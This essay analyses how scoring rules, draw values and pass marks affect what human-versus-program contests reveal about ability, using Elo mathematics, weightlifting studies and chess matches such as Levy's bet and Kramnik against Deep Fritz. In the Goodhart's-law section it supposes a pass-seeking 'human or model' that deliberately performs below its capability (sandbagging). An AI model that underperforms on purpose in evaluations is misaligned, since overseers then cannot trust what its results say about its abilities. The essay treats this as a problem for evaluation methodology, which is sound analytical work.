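# What human-versus-AI contest results reveal under different scoring rules

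## What a contest result can say about ability

Contests between people and computer programs are among the oldest public tests of artificial intelligence. They include chess, Go, poker, quizzes and forecasting world events. A scoring rule turns what happens in a contest into points and a verdict. Some rules count a draw as half a win, others give the weaker side a head start, and a tournament may rank a whole field instead of naming one winner. The same play can count as a success under one rule and a failure under another, and contestants who know the rule can adjust their play to score better under it.

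In an invented example, a chess master rated 2625 plays ten games against a program rated 2800, and the organisers will pay her a prize if she loses none of them. She trades queens early, locks the pawns together so that neither side can break through, and moves her pieces back and forth. All ten games end in draws, and she wins the prize.

The result shows that she can hold this program ten times in a row with this method, which most people could not do. It does not show whether she could beat the program or hold it in an open position. It shows even less about the program. The headline "Human holds machine" would be accurate if the program was unable to open a locked position, but also if it could have done so at some risk and its settings made a safe draw acceptable.

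### Capability and performance

A contestant's capability is the level of performance it can reach when it tries its best, and its contest result may fall below that level. Cognitive scientists have long made a similar distinction between competence, the underlying knowledge, and performance, the behaviour that expresses it. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that comparisons of people with machines need the same distinction. One of his examples is an infant who keeps dropping a favourite toy. She looks ignorant of gravity, but her motor control is poor. When psychologists instead show infants an object floating without support, the infants stare at it for longer, as if surprised, which reveals knowledge that the dropped toy did not. Better tests can also confirm a difference in ability. Chimpanzees cannot pronounce English, so researchers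 taught one sign language, but it still failed to master the grammar.

Firestone focuses mostly on failures that hide an ability, but success can also mislead. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns that neither passing nor failing a single test proves whether a capacity is present.

It is less clear what "tries its best" means for a program. Harding and Sharadin (2024) give a conditional account of capability in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* As Burden (2024) summarizes it in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, a model has a capability if it succeeds at a task when its output is best described as aiming at that task. In the ten draws, the master's moves did not aim at winning, so on this account her failure to win is no evidence that she can't. The same may hold for the program, depending on its settings.

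Capability is therefore something an observer infers. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, make this point about AI benchmarks, whose scores people tend to read as direct measurements. The usual practice of averaging right answers rests, they note, on an old model from educational testing:

observed score = true score + random error

If the error in a test score averages out to zero and is unrelated to the test-taker's ability, asking more questions brings the average score closer to the truth. Jo and Wilson argue that AI systems break this assumption, because the phrasing of a question, the model's settings and the surrounding context all shift scores in a consistent direction. In a contest, what the contestant has to do to succeed also shifts scores this way, for people as well as AI systems.

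That condition is the pass criterion. The master's was "no losses in ten games", which is different from her score of five points out of ten. A player who won nine games and lost one would have scored nine points but received no prize.

### Expected score, Elo rating and performance rating

Chess has the best-developed tools for getting from results to strength, and other contests have borrowed them. The basic quantity is the expected score: average points per game, with a draw usually worth half a point. Elo (1978), in *The Rating of Chessplayers, Past and Present*, describes the system that now carries his name, in which each player has a number and the gap between two numbers predicts the expected score. In the form that Glickman (2025), in *Rating competitors in games with strength-dependent tie probabilities*, gives, the formula is

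E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where d is the player's own rating minus the opponent's. For the master, d is 2625 − 2800 = −175. The exponent is then 175/400, or about 0.44. Ten to that power is about 2.74, and E comes to 1/3.74, or 0.27. Over ten games she should expect 2.7 points. With equal ratings E is 0.5. A player who is 100 points weaker should expect 0.36 a game, one who is 200 points weaker 0.24, and one who is 300 points weaker 0.15.

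Ratings are arbitrary numbers, so only the difference between two ratings is meaningful, and only within the pool of players whose games produced them. If a program has played only other programs and a person has played only other people, their ratings can't be meaningfully compared until some people and programs play each other.

An expected score also combines wins and draws, so it doesn't determine the chance of winning. Szczecinski and Djebbi (2019) point out in *Understanding and Pushing the Limits of the Elo Rating Algorithm* that draws enter Elo's system only implicitly. The master's expected score of 0.27 could mean that she wins 27 per cent of her games and loses the rest, or that she never wins, draws 54 per cent and loses 46 per cent. Her rating would be the same in both cases, but she would be twice as likely to avoid losing a given game in the second.

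A performance rating is the Elo rating at which a contestant's score in one event would be the expected score. The usual shortcut is to take the opponents' average rating and add a number of points that depends on the contestant's percentage score. In the World Chess Federation's rating regulations (FIDE, 2023), a score of 75 per cent adds 193 points and a score of 50 per cent adds none.

The master scored 50 per cent in the ten draws against an opponent rated 2800, so the shortcut gives her a performance rating of 2800. The program scored 50 per cent against an opponent rated 2625, so it gets 2625. Each side ends up with the other's rating. Elo saw that the shortcut gives inconsistent answers in matches between two players and supplied a separate formula for them, which takes the average of the two ratings and adds half the rating gap implied by the score. An even score implies no gap, so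 both sides performed at about 2712. Changing the formula therefore lowers the master's performance rating by almost 90 points.

Chance also makes a result less precise. Elo put the standard deviation of a performance rating (the range that should contain about two thirds of results) at 89 points either way after ten games, 52 after thirty and 28 after a hundred, and he wanted at least thirty games before placing much trust in a rating. Those margins account only for luck, so if the master drew another ninety games behind locked pawns, the margin would shrink but the rating would still measure only locked-pawn chess.

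### How far a result should move an observer

A performance rating gives a best estimate of a contestant's strength, but it does not measure how strongly the result favours that estimate over another. The likelihood ratio measures this by dividing the probability of the result if the contestant is strong by its probability if the contestant is weak. A ratio near 1 means the result is weak evidence either way.

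Suppose an observer wants to know whether the master now plays as well as the program or still plays at the 2625 level her rating suggests. In the invented figures below, "open" means ordinary fighting chess and "locked" means the method she used.

| Player and style | Win | Draw | Loss | Expected score | Chance of no loss in ten games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal, open | 25% | 50% | 25% | 0.50 | 5.6% |
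| Weaker, open | 10% | 34% | 56% | 0.27 | 0.027% |
| Equal, locked | 0% | 92% | 8% | 0.46 | 43% |
| Weaker, locked | 0% | 90% | 10% | 0.45 | 35% |

In open play, an equal player has a 25 per cent chance of winning a single game and a weaker player 10 per cent, so a win has a likelihood ratio of 2.5. A draw has a ratio of about 1.5. A loss has a ratio of about 0.45, which makes it evidence that she is the weaker player. If the games are independent, the ratios multiply. The equal player has a 5.6 per cent chance of getting through all ten games without a loss and the weaker player 0.027 per cent, a ratio of roughly 207.

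The observer multiplies the number by the odds they held before the contest. Someone who began with odds of 20 to 1 against the master being the program's equal should end with odds of about 10 to 1 in favour. Most people have this large shift in mind when they treat such a result as impressive.

With locked pawns, the prize and the pass criterion are the same as before, but the two probabilities are 43 and 35 per cent, and the ratio drops to 1.25. The same observer should move only slightly, from 20 to 1 against to 16 to 1 against.

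Something close to this happens in correspondence chess, where players have days or weeks for a move and may usually consult chess programs. Glickman reports that about 95 per cent of games between the top-rated players end in a draw. If a slightly weaker player would draw a hypothetical 93 per cent, one draw favours the top rating by a likelihood ratio of only 1.02, and ten in a row by about 1.24. These players' Elo-based ratings stagnated, and the International Correspondence Chess Federation asked Glickman for a replacement, which it adopted in 2023. His model lets the probability of a draw rise with the strength of the two players, so a draw is modest evidence about the level of both. This helps when draws come from strong play on both sides, but the model would also give a higher rating to a player who drew by using a trick that works on one particular program.

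### Two ways a scoring rule loses information

The first loss of information comes from compression, because a scoring rule reduces many different performances to one verdict, from which they can't be recovered. In open play, ten draws have a likelihood ratio of about 47 and ten wins have one of about 9,500. Both records pass, and a report of only "passed" has a likelihood ratio of 207 in either case. Compression is worst at the ends of a scale. Burden observes that two test-takers who both get 99 per cent may still differ in capability if the test cannot separate high performers. The chess rating system has the same problem with a perfect score, which is consistent with any sufficiently large gap in strength. FIDE's regulations call the gap "necessarily indeterminate" and enter a notional 800 points.

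Organisers can recover much of the information a result leaves out by publishing every game for analysts to study. *Human and Computer Preferences at Chess* (Regan, Biswas and Zhou, 2014) used chess programs to grade each move in 10,317 games between people by how much worse it was than the program's own choice. Two players with the same score can differ considerably on this measure.

The second loss occurs before anything is recorded, because the rule changes how contestants play. The master in the table has a 0.027 per cent chance of the prize if she plays openly and a 35 per cent chance if she locks the pawns, so she has a strong reason to lock them. A player who is truly the program's equal has a similar incentive. Locking the pawns lowers that player's expected score slightly, from 0.50 to 0.46 a game, but raises the chance of the prize from 5.6 to 43 per cent. If both players go for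 the prize, the games that would have shown the difference between them are never played, so better record-keeping would not reveal it.

What a player is trying to do can affect the quality of individual moves as well as the score, so even move-by-move grading may not measure ability alone. Regan and colleagues found that human players' average error grows as a game becomes lopsided. People may misjudge differences in value when one side is far ahead, or they may rationally take more risks when a mistake matters less. A partial test, comparing players who faced much stronger and much weaker opponents, did not clearly support the risk-taking explanation.

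Elo remarked that measuring a thing disturbs it, as a thermometer changes the temperature of a small cup of water. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) cites the version familiar to economists, Goodhart's law, by which a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. Ratings work well enough in ordinary tournaments because players mostly want the results that the rating counts. Max Euwe, then president of FIDE, assumed this in an introductory note to Elo's book, writing that chess players "do their best". FIDE's regulations do make one exception that fits the concern about players' aims. If a match has a set number of games, those played after one side has already won the match normally don't count for rating.

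Euwe's assumption fails for a pass-seeking contestant, which is a human or model that aims only to maximise its chance of meeting the pass criterion. It takes as much or as little risk as that requires, and if a low score passes, it deliberately performs below its capability, which is known as sandbagging.

Some results are still informative with such a contestant. If the master had to win at least five of ten games to pass, locking the pawns would not help her. On the open-play figures, she would pass about 0.16 per cent of the time and a player as strong as the program about 7.8 per cent, a likelihood ratio of nearly 48. That ratio would not hold if some wilder style of play gave the weaker player a way round this rule too. We should therefore ask of each scoring rule whether a contestant who wants only to pass would still need ability to do so.

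## How a pass mark changes the risks a contestant takes

A weaker player can be the favourite to win a match without playing any single game better than usual, if she can choose between risky and safe play and the pass criterion depends only on who wins the match. Dimitri Bertsekas describes a two-game chess match of this kind in his 2015 MIT lecture slides on dynamic programming, a method that solves a sequence of decisions by starting from the last one.

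### The two-game match

A draw counts as half a point, and if the players are level after two games, they play a deciding game, which the weaker player must win to take the match. Before each game she chooses a style. Bold play wins less than half the time and otherwise loses, while timid play either draws or loses. Cut the Knot's *Right Strategy for a Weaker Player* works through the match assuming that bold play wins 45 per cent of games and timid play draws 90 per cent.

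Her expected score is the same in both styles. Bold play earns 0.45 × 1 = 0.45 points a game and timid play earns 0.90 × 0.5 = 0.45. On the Elo formula, that makes her about 35 points weaker than her opponent however she plays. Her chance of winning the match does depend on her choices, and it is easiest to find by working backwards:

- **The decider.** Timid play cannot win, so she plays boldly and wins 45 per cent of the time.
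- **Game two, ahead 1–0.** With timid play she draws and takes the match 90 per cent of the time, and after a loss she still has the decider: 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.45 = 0.945. Bold play gives only 0.45 + 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.698.
- **Game two, behind 0–1.** A draw loses the match, so timid play is worth nothing. With bold play she has to win this game and then the decider: 0.45 × 0.45 = 0.2025.
- **Game two, level after a draw.** Bold play wins the match at once 45 per cent of the time. Timid play at best reaches the decider: 0.90 × 0.45 = 0.405.
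- **Game one.** Bold play leads to 0.45 × 0.945 + 0.55 × 0.2025 = 0.537. Timid play leads to 0.90 × 0.45 + 0.10 × 0.2025 = 0.425.

Her best plan is therefore to play timidly when she is ahead and boldly otherwise. This gives her a 54 per cent chance of beating a stronger opponent. The alternatives give her a much lower chance, although they all earn the same average number of points.

| Plan | 2 points after two games | 1½ points | 1 point (decider) | ½ or 0 points | Average points | Wins the match |
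|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always bold | 20.25% | – | 49.5% | 30.25% | 0.90 | 43% |
| Timid until the decider | – | – | 81% | 19% | 0.90 | 36% |
| Timid only when ahead | – | 40.5% | 29.25% | 30.25% | 0.90 | 54% |

The player who is always bold sometimes wins 2–0, which wastes half a point because 1½ would have won the match. The player who turns timid when ahead gives up those big wins but wins narrowly more often. When she loses the match, she loses 0–2. In effect, she moves points from matches where they make no difference to matches where they do. A draw is worth nothing to her when she is behind and as much as a win when she is ahead.

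A match victory is then very weak evidence of strength. Suppose an equal player wins half her bold games, has the same timid style and follows the same plan. She wins the match 60 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for the weaker player, so a victory has a likelihood ratio of about 1.1. If the equal player ignores the match score and plays boldly throughout, she wins only 50 per cent of the time. For an observer who knew how both players behaved, a match victory would then be slight evidence that the winner is the weaker player.

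### An opponent who adapts

These figures assume that the opponent lets her have the kind of game she wants. Cut the Knot records a reader's remark that the strategy depends on the opponent's style. An opponent who has lost the first game gains nothing from a draw, so he has good reason to avoid one. If he can make the second game one that she wins 45 per cent of the time and loses 55 per cent, however she plays, her chance of winning the match after taking the first game drops from 94.5 to 69.8 per cent. Her chance at the start of the match drops to 43 per cent, the same as if she always played boldly.

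He could also copy her by playing safe when he leads, drawing 90 per cent of those games and losing 10 per cent. To come back from 0–1, she would then have to win a game he rarely loses and then the decider, and her chance of doing both would fall from about 20 per cent to 4.5 per cent. If he still can't stop her drawing when she is ahead, her overall chance of winning the match is 45 per cent, the same as in a single bold game, so her advantage came from being the only one who adjusted to the match score.

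A chess program that chooses every move as if the current game were the only one does not adapt to the match score unless its operators change its settings between games. A person who knows this can plan around the score.

### Average, spread and pass mark

The same reasoning applies to any contest with a threshold. Let *t* be the pass mark, *m* the contestant's average result and *s* the spread of her results, measured as a standard deviation. If the results follow a bell curve,

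chance of passing = 1 − Φ((t − m)/s)

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below a point z standard deviations above its centre. The fraction measures how far the mark is above her average, counted in spreads. If her average is below the mark, a larger spread shrinks that distance and improves her chances. If her average is above the mark, a larger spread makes failure more likely, so she should be as consistent as she can.

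In one example, the pass mark is 50, a weaker contestant averages 45 and a stronger one averages 55. Each can choose a cautious style with a spread of 5 or a risky one with a spread of 20.

| Contestant | Passes with spread 5 | Passes with spread 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker, average 45 | 15.9% | 40.1% |
| Stronger, average 55 | 84.1% | 59.9% |

If both contestants have a spread of 5, the stronger one passes 84.1 per cent of the time and the weaker one 15.9 per cent, a ratio of about 5.3. If each picks the spread that gives her the best chance of passing, the stronger contestant stays at 5 and the weaker one moves to 20, which raises the weaker one's pass rate to 40.1 per cent and lowers the ratio to about 2.1. An observer who began with even odds on which of the two was playing would be 84 per cent sure it was the stronger one after a pass in the first case, and 68 per cent sure in the second.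 A failure loses less of its value as evidence, since the weaker contestant is 5.3 times as likely to fail as the stronger one in the first case and 3.8 times as likely in the second.

The wild style would be worth choosing even if it made her play much worse on average. With a spread of 20, the weaker contestant's average could fall from 45 to 30 before her chance of passing dropped back to 15.9 per cent. A contestant who only wants to pass may therefore look considerably weaker than she is on every measure except whether she passes.

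Raising the pass mark makes a pass much stronger evidence of ability if spreads are fixed, but not if contestants can choose them. At a mark of 60, with both spreads fixed at 5, the stronger contestant is about 117 times as likely to pass as the weaker one. But both average less than 60, so if they can choose, both use the wild style. They then pass 40.1 and 22.7 per cent of the time, a ratio of only 1.8. At a mark of 40, caution is the best choice for both. Nearly everyone then passes, so a pass is almost no evidence of which contestant is stronger, but the weaker one is about 117 times as likely to fail. When contestants can choose their own risk, failing an easy test can therefore be more informative than passing a hard one.

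Publishing the score as well as the verdict also helps show which contestant is stronger, but a higher score is not always evidence of greater strength. Suppose the pass mark is 50 and each contestant chooses the spread of scores that gives her the best chance of passing. The stronger contestant is then about 4.5 times as likely as the weaker one to score 55. But the weaker contestant is about ten times as likely to score 70, because the stronger one plays cautiously and almost never scores that high.

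The bell curve is symmetrical, so a contestant whose average is below the pass mark can approach a 50 per cent chance of passing by making their results more variable, but can't exceed it. The chess player reached 54 per cent because her results were lopsided, with many narrow wins and some heavy defeats. If contestants can make their results lopsided in this way, as well as more variable, the formula understates how much a weaker contestant can gain.

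### Bold and timid play in gambling

Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage studied the same choice in a gambling problem called red and black. A gambler bets at even stakes on a series of independent games and stops when she reaches a target or goes broke. In *How to Gamble If You Must*, Siegrist defines timid play as making the minimum bet every time. Bold play means betting everything she has, or just enough to reach the target if that is less. Dubins and Savage proved that bold play is optimal when the chance of winning each bet is one half or less. Pontiggia (2005) recounts in *Two-Person Red-and-Black with Bet-Dependent Win Probabilities* that Ross later proved timid play is optimal when the chance is one half or more.

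Random Services' *Timid Play* gives the formula for a gambler who bets one dollar at a time. If she wins each bet with probability *p* and loses it with probability *q*, her chance of turning *x* dollars into *a* dollars is

((q/p)^x − 1) / ((q/p)^a − 1)

when *p* is not one half. Suppose she has 50 dollars, needs 100 and wins 45 per cent of her bets. If she stakes all 50 at once, she succeeds 45 per cent of the time. With ten-dollar bets she succeeds 27 per cent of the time, and with one-dollar bets about once in 23,000 attempts. She loses ten cents on average for every dollar she bets, and the one-dollar gambler bets far more money in total before she finishes. A gambler who wins 55 per cent of her bets is in the opposite position. Small bets make her almost certain to reach the target, while a single large one gives her only 55 per cent.

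In red and black the casino doesn't change its behaviour, so the result has the same weakness as the chess match. Pontiggia's paper deals with this by giving the gambler an opponent who also chooses his bets. Each player tries to win all the other's money. A player who bets a larger share of the total stake has a better chance of winning it, but the game multiplies the disadvantaged player's chance by a factor below one. Pontiggia proves that in equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, the disadvantaged player bets everything and the favoured player bets one unit at a time.

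The weaker player's chance of winning depends a good deal on how cautiously the favoured player bets. Suppose each player starts with five units and the penalty is 0.9. If both staked everything at once, the weaker player would win 45 per cent of the time. If the favoured player bets one unit at a time instead, she has to win five bets in a row, and her chance falls to about 30 per cent, although betting boldly is still her best reply.

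Pontiggia also describes a version in which bold betting does not help. The chance of winning a round is fixed, and the winner gains only what the opponent bet. Betting more increases a player's possible loss but not the possible gain, so both players do best by betting the minimum. A weaker contestant can benefit from risk only where the contest offers a larger gain in return.

### Evidence from weightlifting

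The theory describes what a contestant should do if she cares only about passing. In most sports, it is hard to check whether people do this, because observers see the result of a risk but not how much risk the athlete meant to take. Weightlifting is an exception because lifters announce the weight before they try to lift it.

Genakos and Pagliero (2012), in *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments*, used this to separate risk from performance. Their data cover 3,763 athletes and 41,550 attempts at Olympic Games and at World and European Championships between 1990 and 2006. Each athlete has three attempts at the snatch (lifting the bar overhead in one movement) and three at the clean and jerk (lifting it in two). The best lift of each kind counts towards the final score. A heavier bar earns more if the lift succeeds, but the lift is more likely to fail. Genakos and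 Pagliero compared the same athlete at different stages of the same competition, so that lasting differences in strength between athletes would not distort the result.

Athletes in sixth place announced at least 1.8 kilograms more than they did in first place, which is half the usual increase from one attempt to the next. That estimate accounts for the effect of earlier attempts on an athlete's current rank. Simpler comparisons in the same paper gave a difference of 0.65 to 0.89 kilograms. Athletes who were close behind one rival and well ahead of the next announced about 1.2 kilograms more than those with close rivals on both sides, while athletes who were far behind one rival and just ahead of the next announced about 1.2 kilograms less.

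The best evidence that lifters respond to a pass mark is that athletes in fourth place, just outside the medals, announced 0.235 kilograms more than those in third. Among neighbouring positions, only the difference between first and second place was larger, at 0.397 kilograms. A general tendency to try harder when behind would not explain a jump exactly where the rewards change, although prizes for rank among many contestants also create other incentives.

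Below sixth place, announcements fall again, and beyond seventeenth place they are no different from the leader's. The pass-mark formula explains part of this. A contestant whose average is 5 points below the mark gains 24 percentage points by widening their spread from 5 to 20, but a contestant 40 points below gains only about 2. Someone who cared only about a medal would still take those 2 percentage points. Lifters near the bottom apparently don't, perhaps because finishing twentieth instead of twenty-fifth matters to them.

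The effects are also modest. Each extra kilogram lowered the chance of a successful lift by about 1.2 percentage points, so the additional risk taken in sixth place lowered it by roughly 2 points. This is a much smaller change than the fourfold change in spread that reduced the likelihood ratio from 5.3 to 2.1. If contestants adjust their risks only as much as these lifters did, a pass keeps more of its value as evidence than the worked example suggests.

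Genakos and Pagliero's other main finding is about performance and does not follow from the theory. At the same announced weight, an athlete was at least 10 percentage points more likely to succeed in sixth place than in first. Tiredness and the closeness of the competition did not explain the difference. Genakos and Pagliero suspect psychological pressure, partly because athletes also did worse at more prestigious events, but they leave the cause open. They found that an athlete would not gain by failing on purpose to drop down the ranking, because losing an attempt would hurt her chances more than the lower rank would help them. The performance gap means that a leader's result can understate her ability even when she is trying her hardest.

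Nishihata and Otani (2024), in *Reference Points, Risk-Taking Behavior, and Competitive Outcomes in Sequential Settings*, looked more closely at what lifters know when they choose a weight. They analysed about 246,500 cases from bench press competitions, mostly amateur events without prize money. A lifter has about a minute after each attempt to declare her next weight. By then she knows what the rival just below her will try next, but she has to guess what the rival just above her will try. Nishihata and Otani therefore estimated that weight from the rival's record and earlier attempts.

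Lifters reacted strongly to the rival ranked above them. For every kilogram by which that rival's expected attempt exceeded their own best lift of the day, they raised their second attempt by about 0.45 kilograms and their third by 0.41. Men responded more than women. On the third lift, attempts to overtake also succeeded about 3 percentage points less often, even after allowing for the weight on the bar.

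Each kilogram of pressure from the rival below also raised the attempted weight, by about 0.11 kilograms on the second attempt and 0.06 on the third. Being ahead is a weaker reason for a lifter to play safe than it was for the chess player, because her lead is less secure. If the rival below has declared a weight greater than the lifter's best lift, she is below the mark she will probably need. Nishihata and Otani's model also predicts that she should declare slightly more than the rival. Whether she should be cautious depends on where she expects the pass mark to end up, and her present rank is only a rough guide to that.

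The two weightlifting studies differ on how well lifters perform when they have a position to defend. In Genakos and Pagliero's study, leaders failed more often. In Nishihata and Otani's, lifters were about 3 percentage points more likely to succeed on the third attempt when a rival ranked below them had already passed their best lift. The first study measures the effect of leading, while the second measures the effect of being in danger of losing a place. Olympic medals may also bring more pressure than an amateur ranking. Nishihata and Otani also simulated competitions without pressure from rivals, in which most lifters chose lighter weights and had a lower expected result, though some did better. Their estimates depend on the assumption that rivals' choices are unrelated to the lifter's own condition on the day.

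Evidence from team sport is less favourable to the theory. *Leading-Effect, Risk-Taking, and Sabotage in Two-Stage Tournaments* examined professional teams that began a two-stage contest from unequal positions. The data did not support one prediction, that teams which were behind would take more risks in the final stage because they had nothing to lose. Lifters may find it easier to take more risk. A lifter can decide alone to add two kilograms to the bar, whereas a team that wants a riskier game also depends on its opponents, who may prefer a cautious one.

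## Draws that count as half, as a pass or as nothing

Chess players have an easier way to play safe than weightlifters do, because a chess game can end with neither side beaten. How much such a result is worth depends on the scoring rule. The draw value, *d*, measures it on a scale from 0, where only wins count, to 1, where a draw is a pass. Ordinary chess scoring, with half a point for a draw, sets *d* at 0.5. The worth of a style of play is then

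worth = P(win) + d × P(draw)

where P(win) and P(draw) are the chances of winning and drawing a game in that style.

Suppose a player facing a stronger opponent can choose between a solid style and a sharp one, with these invented results:

| Style | Win | Draw | Loss | Worth at d = 0 | Worth at d = 0.5 | Worth at d = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solid | 5% | 70% | 25% | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.75 |
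| Sharp | 25% | 15% | 60% | 0.25 | 0.325 | 0.40 |

The styles are equally good when 0.05 + 0.70d = 0.25 + 0.15d, which gives d = 0.20/0.55, or about 0.36. She should play solidly if d is higher than that and sharply if it is lower. If an organiser pays her only for wins, her typical record over twenty games is five wins, three draws and twelve losses. If the organiser pays for every game she doesn't lose, it is one win, fourteen draws and five losses. An observer who counted each draw as half a point and applied the Elo formula would rate her 127 points below her opponent from the first record and 70 points below from the second, although her ability is the same.

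Chess players often give the opposite advice. Regan and colleagues describe the conventional wisdom that a lower-rated player should attack and try to scare the stronger one, rather than defend and try to draw. Attacking would be a mistake for this player under ordinary scoring.

How much a draw is worth to the opponent also affects what it can prove. In 1969 David Levy, a Scottish chess champion, needed a draw in the last round of a qualifying tournament to become an International Master. His opponent, the Yugoslav grandmaster Svetozar Gligoric, was one of the best players in the world and needed a draw to reach the next stage. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of David Levy* (2006), Levy recalls that the game lasted about ten minutes. The draw earned Levy his title, but Gligoric had no reason to try to win, so it was no evidence that Levy could hold him.

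### Levy's bet

Levy had already made a bet under which a draw counted as a pass for him alone. In *The Levy Bet*, Levy and Newborn (1982) describe how it began at a party in Edinburgh in August 1968. John McCarthy, a leading AI researcher from Stanford, lost a friendly game to Levy and said a program would be able to beat Levy within ten years. Levy offered to bet £500, more than half his yearly salary, against it. McCarthy took half the bet, and their host, the AI researcher Donald Michie, took the other half. Michie later doubled his share and two more people joined, bringing the total to £1,250.

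Nobody wrote down the terms of Levy's bet. In the oral history, Levy recalled that he would collect the money if he had not been defeated by the end of August 1978. Levy (1984) says more specifically, in *The intelligent gamer*, that he had bet that no program would win a match against him. He could therefore lose a game and still win the bet, as long as he at least tied the match. In each of two earlier two-game matches, Levy won the first game and nobody played the second, because he could no longer lose the match.

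The deciding match was played over six games in Toronto in August 1978. Levy's opponent was Chess 4.7, the reigning computer champion, written at Northwestern University. Levy (1978) described his method as "doing nothing, but doing it very carefully". The program could calculate only a limited number of moves ahead, so Levy checked that it had no short tactical trick and otherwise made quiet moves whose purpose would become clear only much later. He waited for the program to weaken its own position.

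The plan nearly failed in the first game, when Levy underestimated a sacrifice and ended up three pawns down, but the program could not convert its advantage and the game was drawn. He won the next two games with the same method. With 2½ points, he needed only half a point from the last three games to tie the match and win the bet, so he could risk trying to out-calculate the program in the fourth. The moves in Chessprogramming wiki's *Levy versus Chess 1978* show that he chose the Latvian Gambit, a risky opening that he later called unsound. He lost, went back to his plan of doing nothing, and won the fifth game and the match by 3½ to 1½.

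Levy scored 3½ points from the four games he played cautiously and none from the one he played sharply. A single game is little evidence, but it suggests that caution gave Levy more wins as well as fewer losses. If so, caution was the better style for him however much a draw counted, and the bet did not lead him to play worse.

The match showed that Chess 4.7 could not beat a strong master who knew how to avoid its strengths, but it left the size of the gap between them very uncertain. Levy's score of 3½ out of five implies a gap of about 147 Elo points. In the oral history, Levy guessed that the program was at least 200 points weaker than he was. In 1984 he had rated the program at around 1850, apparently on the American scale, where his own rating would have been about 2510.

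*Computer slayer* (Keene, 1989) quotes Michie's view that Levy's method worked well against computers but was "not effective against human masters". Other people could learn it quickly. Levy spent about an hour briefing Dominic Lawson, a former county player of roughly 2250 strength, before a game against Deep Thought, which had recently beaten the grandmaster Bent Larsen. Lawson ran short of time and lost, but by Michie's account he first put the program in extreme danger.

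The method stopped working when programs could calculate far enough ahead. Levy played Deep Thought at the end of 1989 and reached a very good position in the first game, but lost all four games.

### Kramnik against Deep Fritz

In October 2002 Vladimir Kramnik, then one of two rival world champions, played eight games in Bahrain against the chess program Deep Fritz. Each draw counted as half a point, and the match ended 4–4 with two wins each and four draws. Kramnik had practised against a copy of the program for months.

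In the first game, Kramnik exchanged queens on the eighth move and built a blockade. Fritz won a useless pawn. ChessBase's *The Berlin Wall Holds. Short Draw in Game 1* (2002) explains that the program counted the pawn as an advantage because it did not detect that its king could never get through. ChessBase makes Fritz, so it had no obvious motive to exaggerate this flaw. The draw is good evidence that Kramnik could defend this type of position and that Fritz misjudged it.

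Kramnik won the next two games in simplified positions. In the fourth he again exchanged queens and reached a better endgame, but Fritz held the draw. According to ChessBase's *Fritz Tries a New Twist and Earns a Draw in Game 4* (2002), the program defended almost perfectly once Kramnik had simplified further, so this draw is evidence of its defensive ability.

The Fritz team then chose openings that kept the queens on the board. Kramnik lost the fifth game through a blunder. In the sixth he sacrificed a knight for an attack, but Fritz defended, and Kramnik resigned in a position he could have held. He drew the last two games quickly, the eighth in only 21 moves. ChessBase's *Fritz Defends to Draw Game 8 and the Match!* (2002) reports that Fritz avoided a sharp opening in that game, after which Kramnik could have played for a win only by taking extreme risks. He offered a draw instead, and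 received $800,000 for the tied match.

Those last two draws provide little evidence of whether Kramnik could resist Fritz in an open fight, because neither side started one. He lost both games that did test this. His even score came from three points out of four in the first half of the match, when he mostly got the simplified positions he wanted, none from the next two games, when he didn't, and one from the two short draws.

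### Tang against Leela

In 2018, Andrew Tang, an American grandmaster known for very fast chess, played Leela Chess Zero, a program that had learned by playing against itself. Lichess' *GM Andrew Tang Defends Humanity Against Leela Chess Zero* reports 44 games, most with 15 seconds for each side. Tang won one, drew six and lost 37.

Under ordinary scoring, Tang got 4 points out of 44, which corresponds to a deficit of exactly 400 Elo points. His record would be 1 out of 44 if only wins counted and 7 out of 44 if a draw were a pass. The choice of rule matters even more in the eight games played at one minute a side, where he had three draws and no wins. He would have passed three of those games if a draw were a pass, but none if only wins counted.

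In all three of those draws Tang built a fortress, a defensive position that the stronger side cannot break into. Leela's software could neither offer nor accept a draw, so Tang had to keep moving until the game was drawn under the fifty-move rule, which applies after each side has made fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. One game lasted 170 moves. Tang had to play out these drawn positions with seconds left, whereas Kramnik could agree to a draw with Fritz's operators.

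Tang's draws show that he could find and hold fortresses very quickly against this version of Leela, but not whether he could do so when the program had time to avoid them. He lost all six of the slower games. Leela was also running on a single consumer graphics card, and Lichess thought Leela might have done better by using more of its time. Tang's one win came after Leela spent less than a tenth of a second on a move that lost its queen.

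### First to six wins

The 1984–85 world championship match between Anatoly Karpov and Garry Kasparov gave no points for draws. The title would go to the first player to win six games, however long that took. A draw led to another game at the same match score, so the rule did not set the value of a draw at 0.

Let *p* be a player's chance of winning the next decisive game, meaning the next game that isn't drawn. Her chance of winning the match is then

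V = p × V(after a win) + (1 − p) × V(after a loss)

When a draw counts as nothing, it leaves a player's expected result unchanged. If a loss is worth 0 and a win is worth 1, a draw is therefore worth *p*, the player's chance of winning a game that isn't drawn. For two equal players *p* is 0.5, the same value a draw has under ordinary scoring, so neither has reason to take extra risks.

The rule is harsh for a weaker player. The player in the table at the start wins 29 per cent of her decisive games if she plays sharply and 17 per cent if she plays solidly. She would win a first-to-six match only about 7 per cent of the time with the sharp style and about 0.5 per cent with the solid style, so she should play sharply. She can't pass by drawing, so a match victory is much better evidence of strength than it was in the two-game match.

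Draws lengthen the match. Karpov won four of the first nine games and led 5–0 after 27. By then, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Rematch question up in air after Kasparov wins world chess title*, Kasparov had switched from attack to a more defensive style meant to wear Karpov down. If the opponent is getting tired, *p* rises with every draw, and a draw is worth more than its value in the formula. Kasparov won game 32, and then games 47 and 48.

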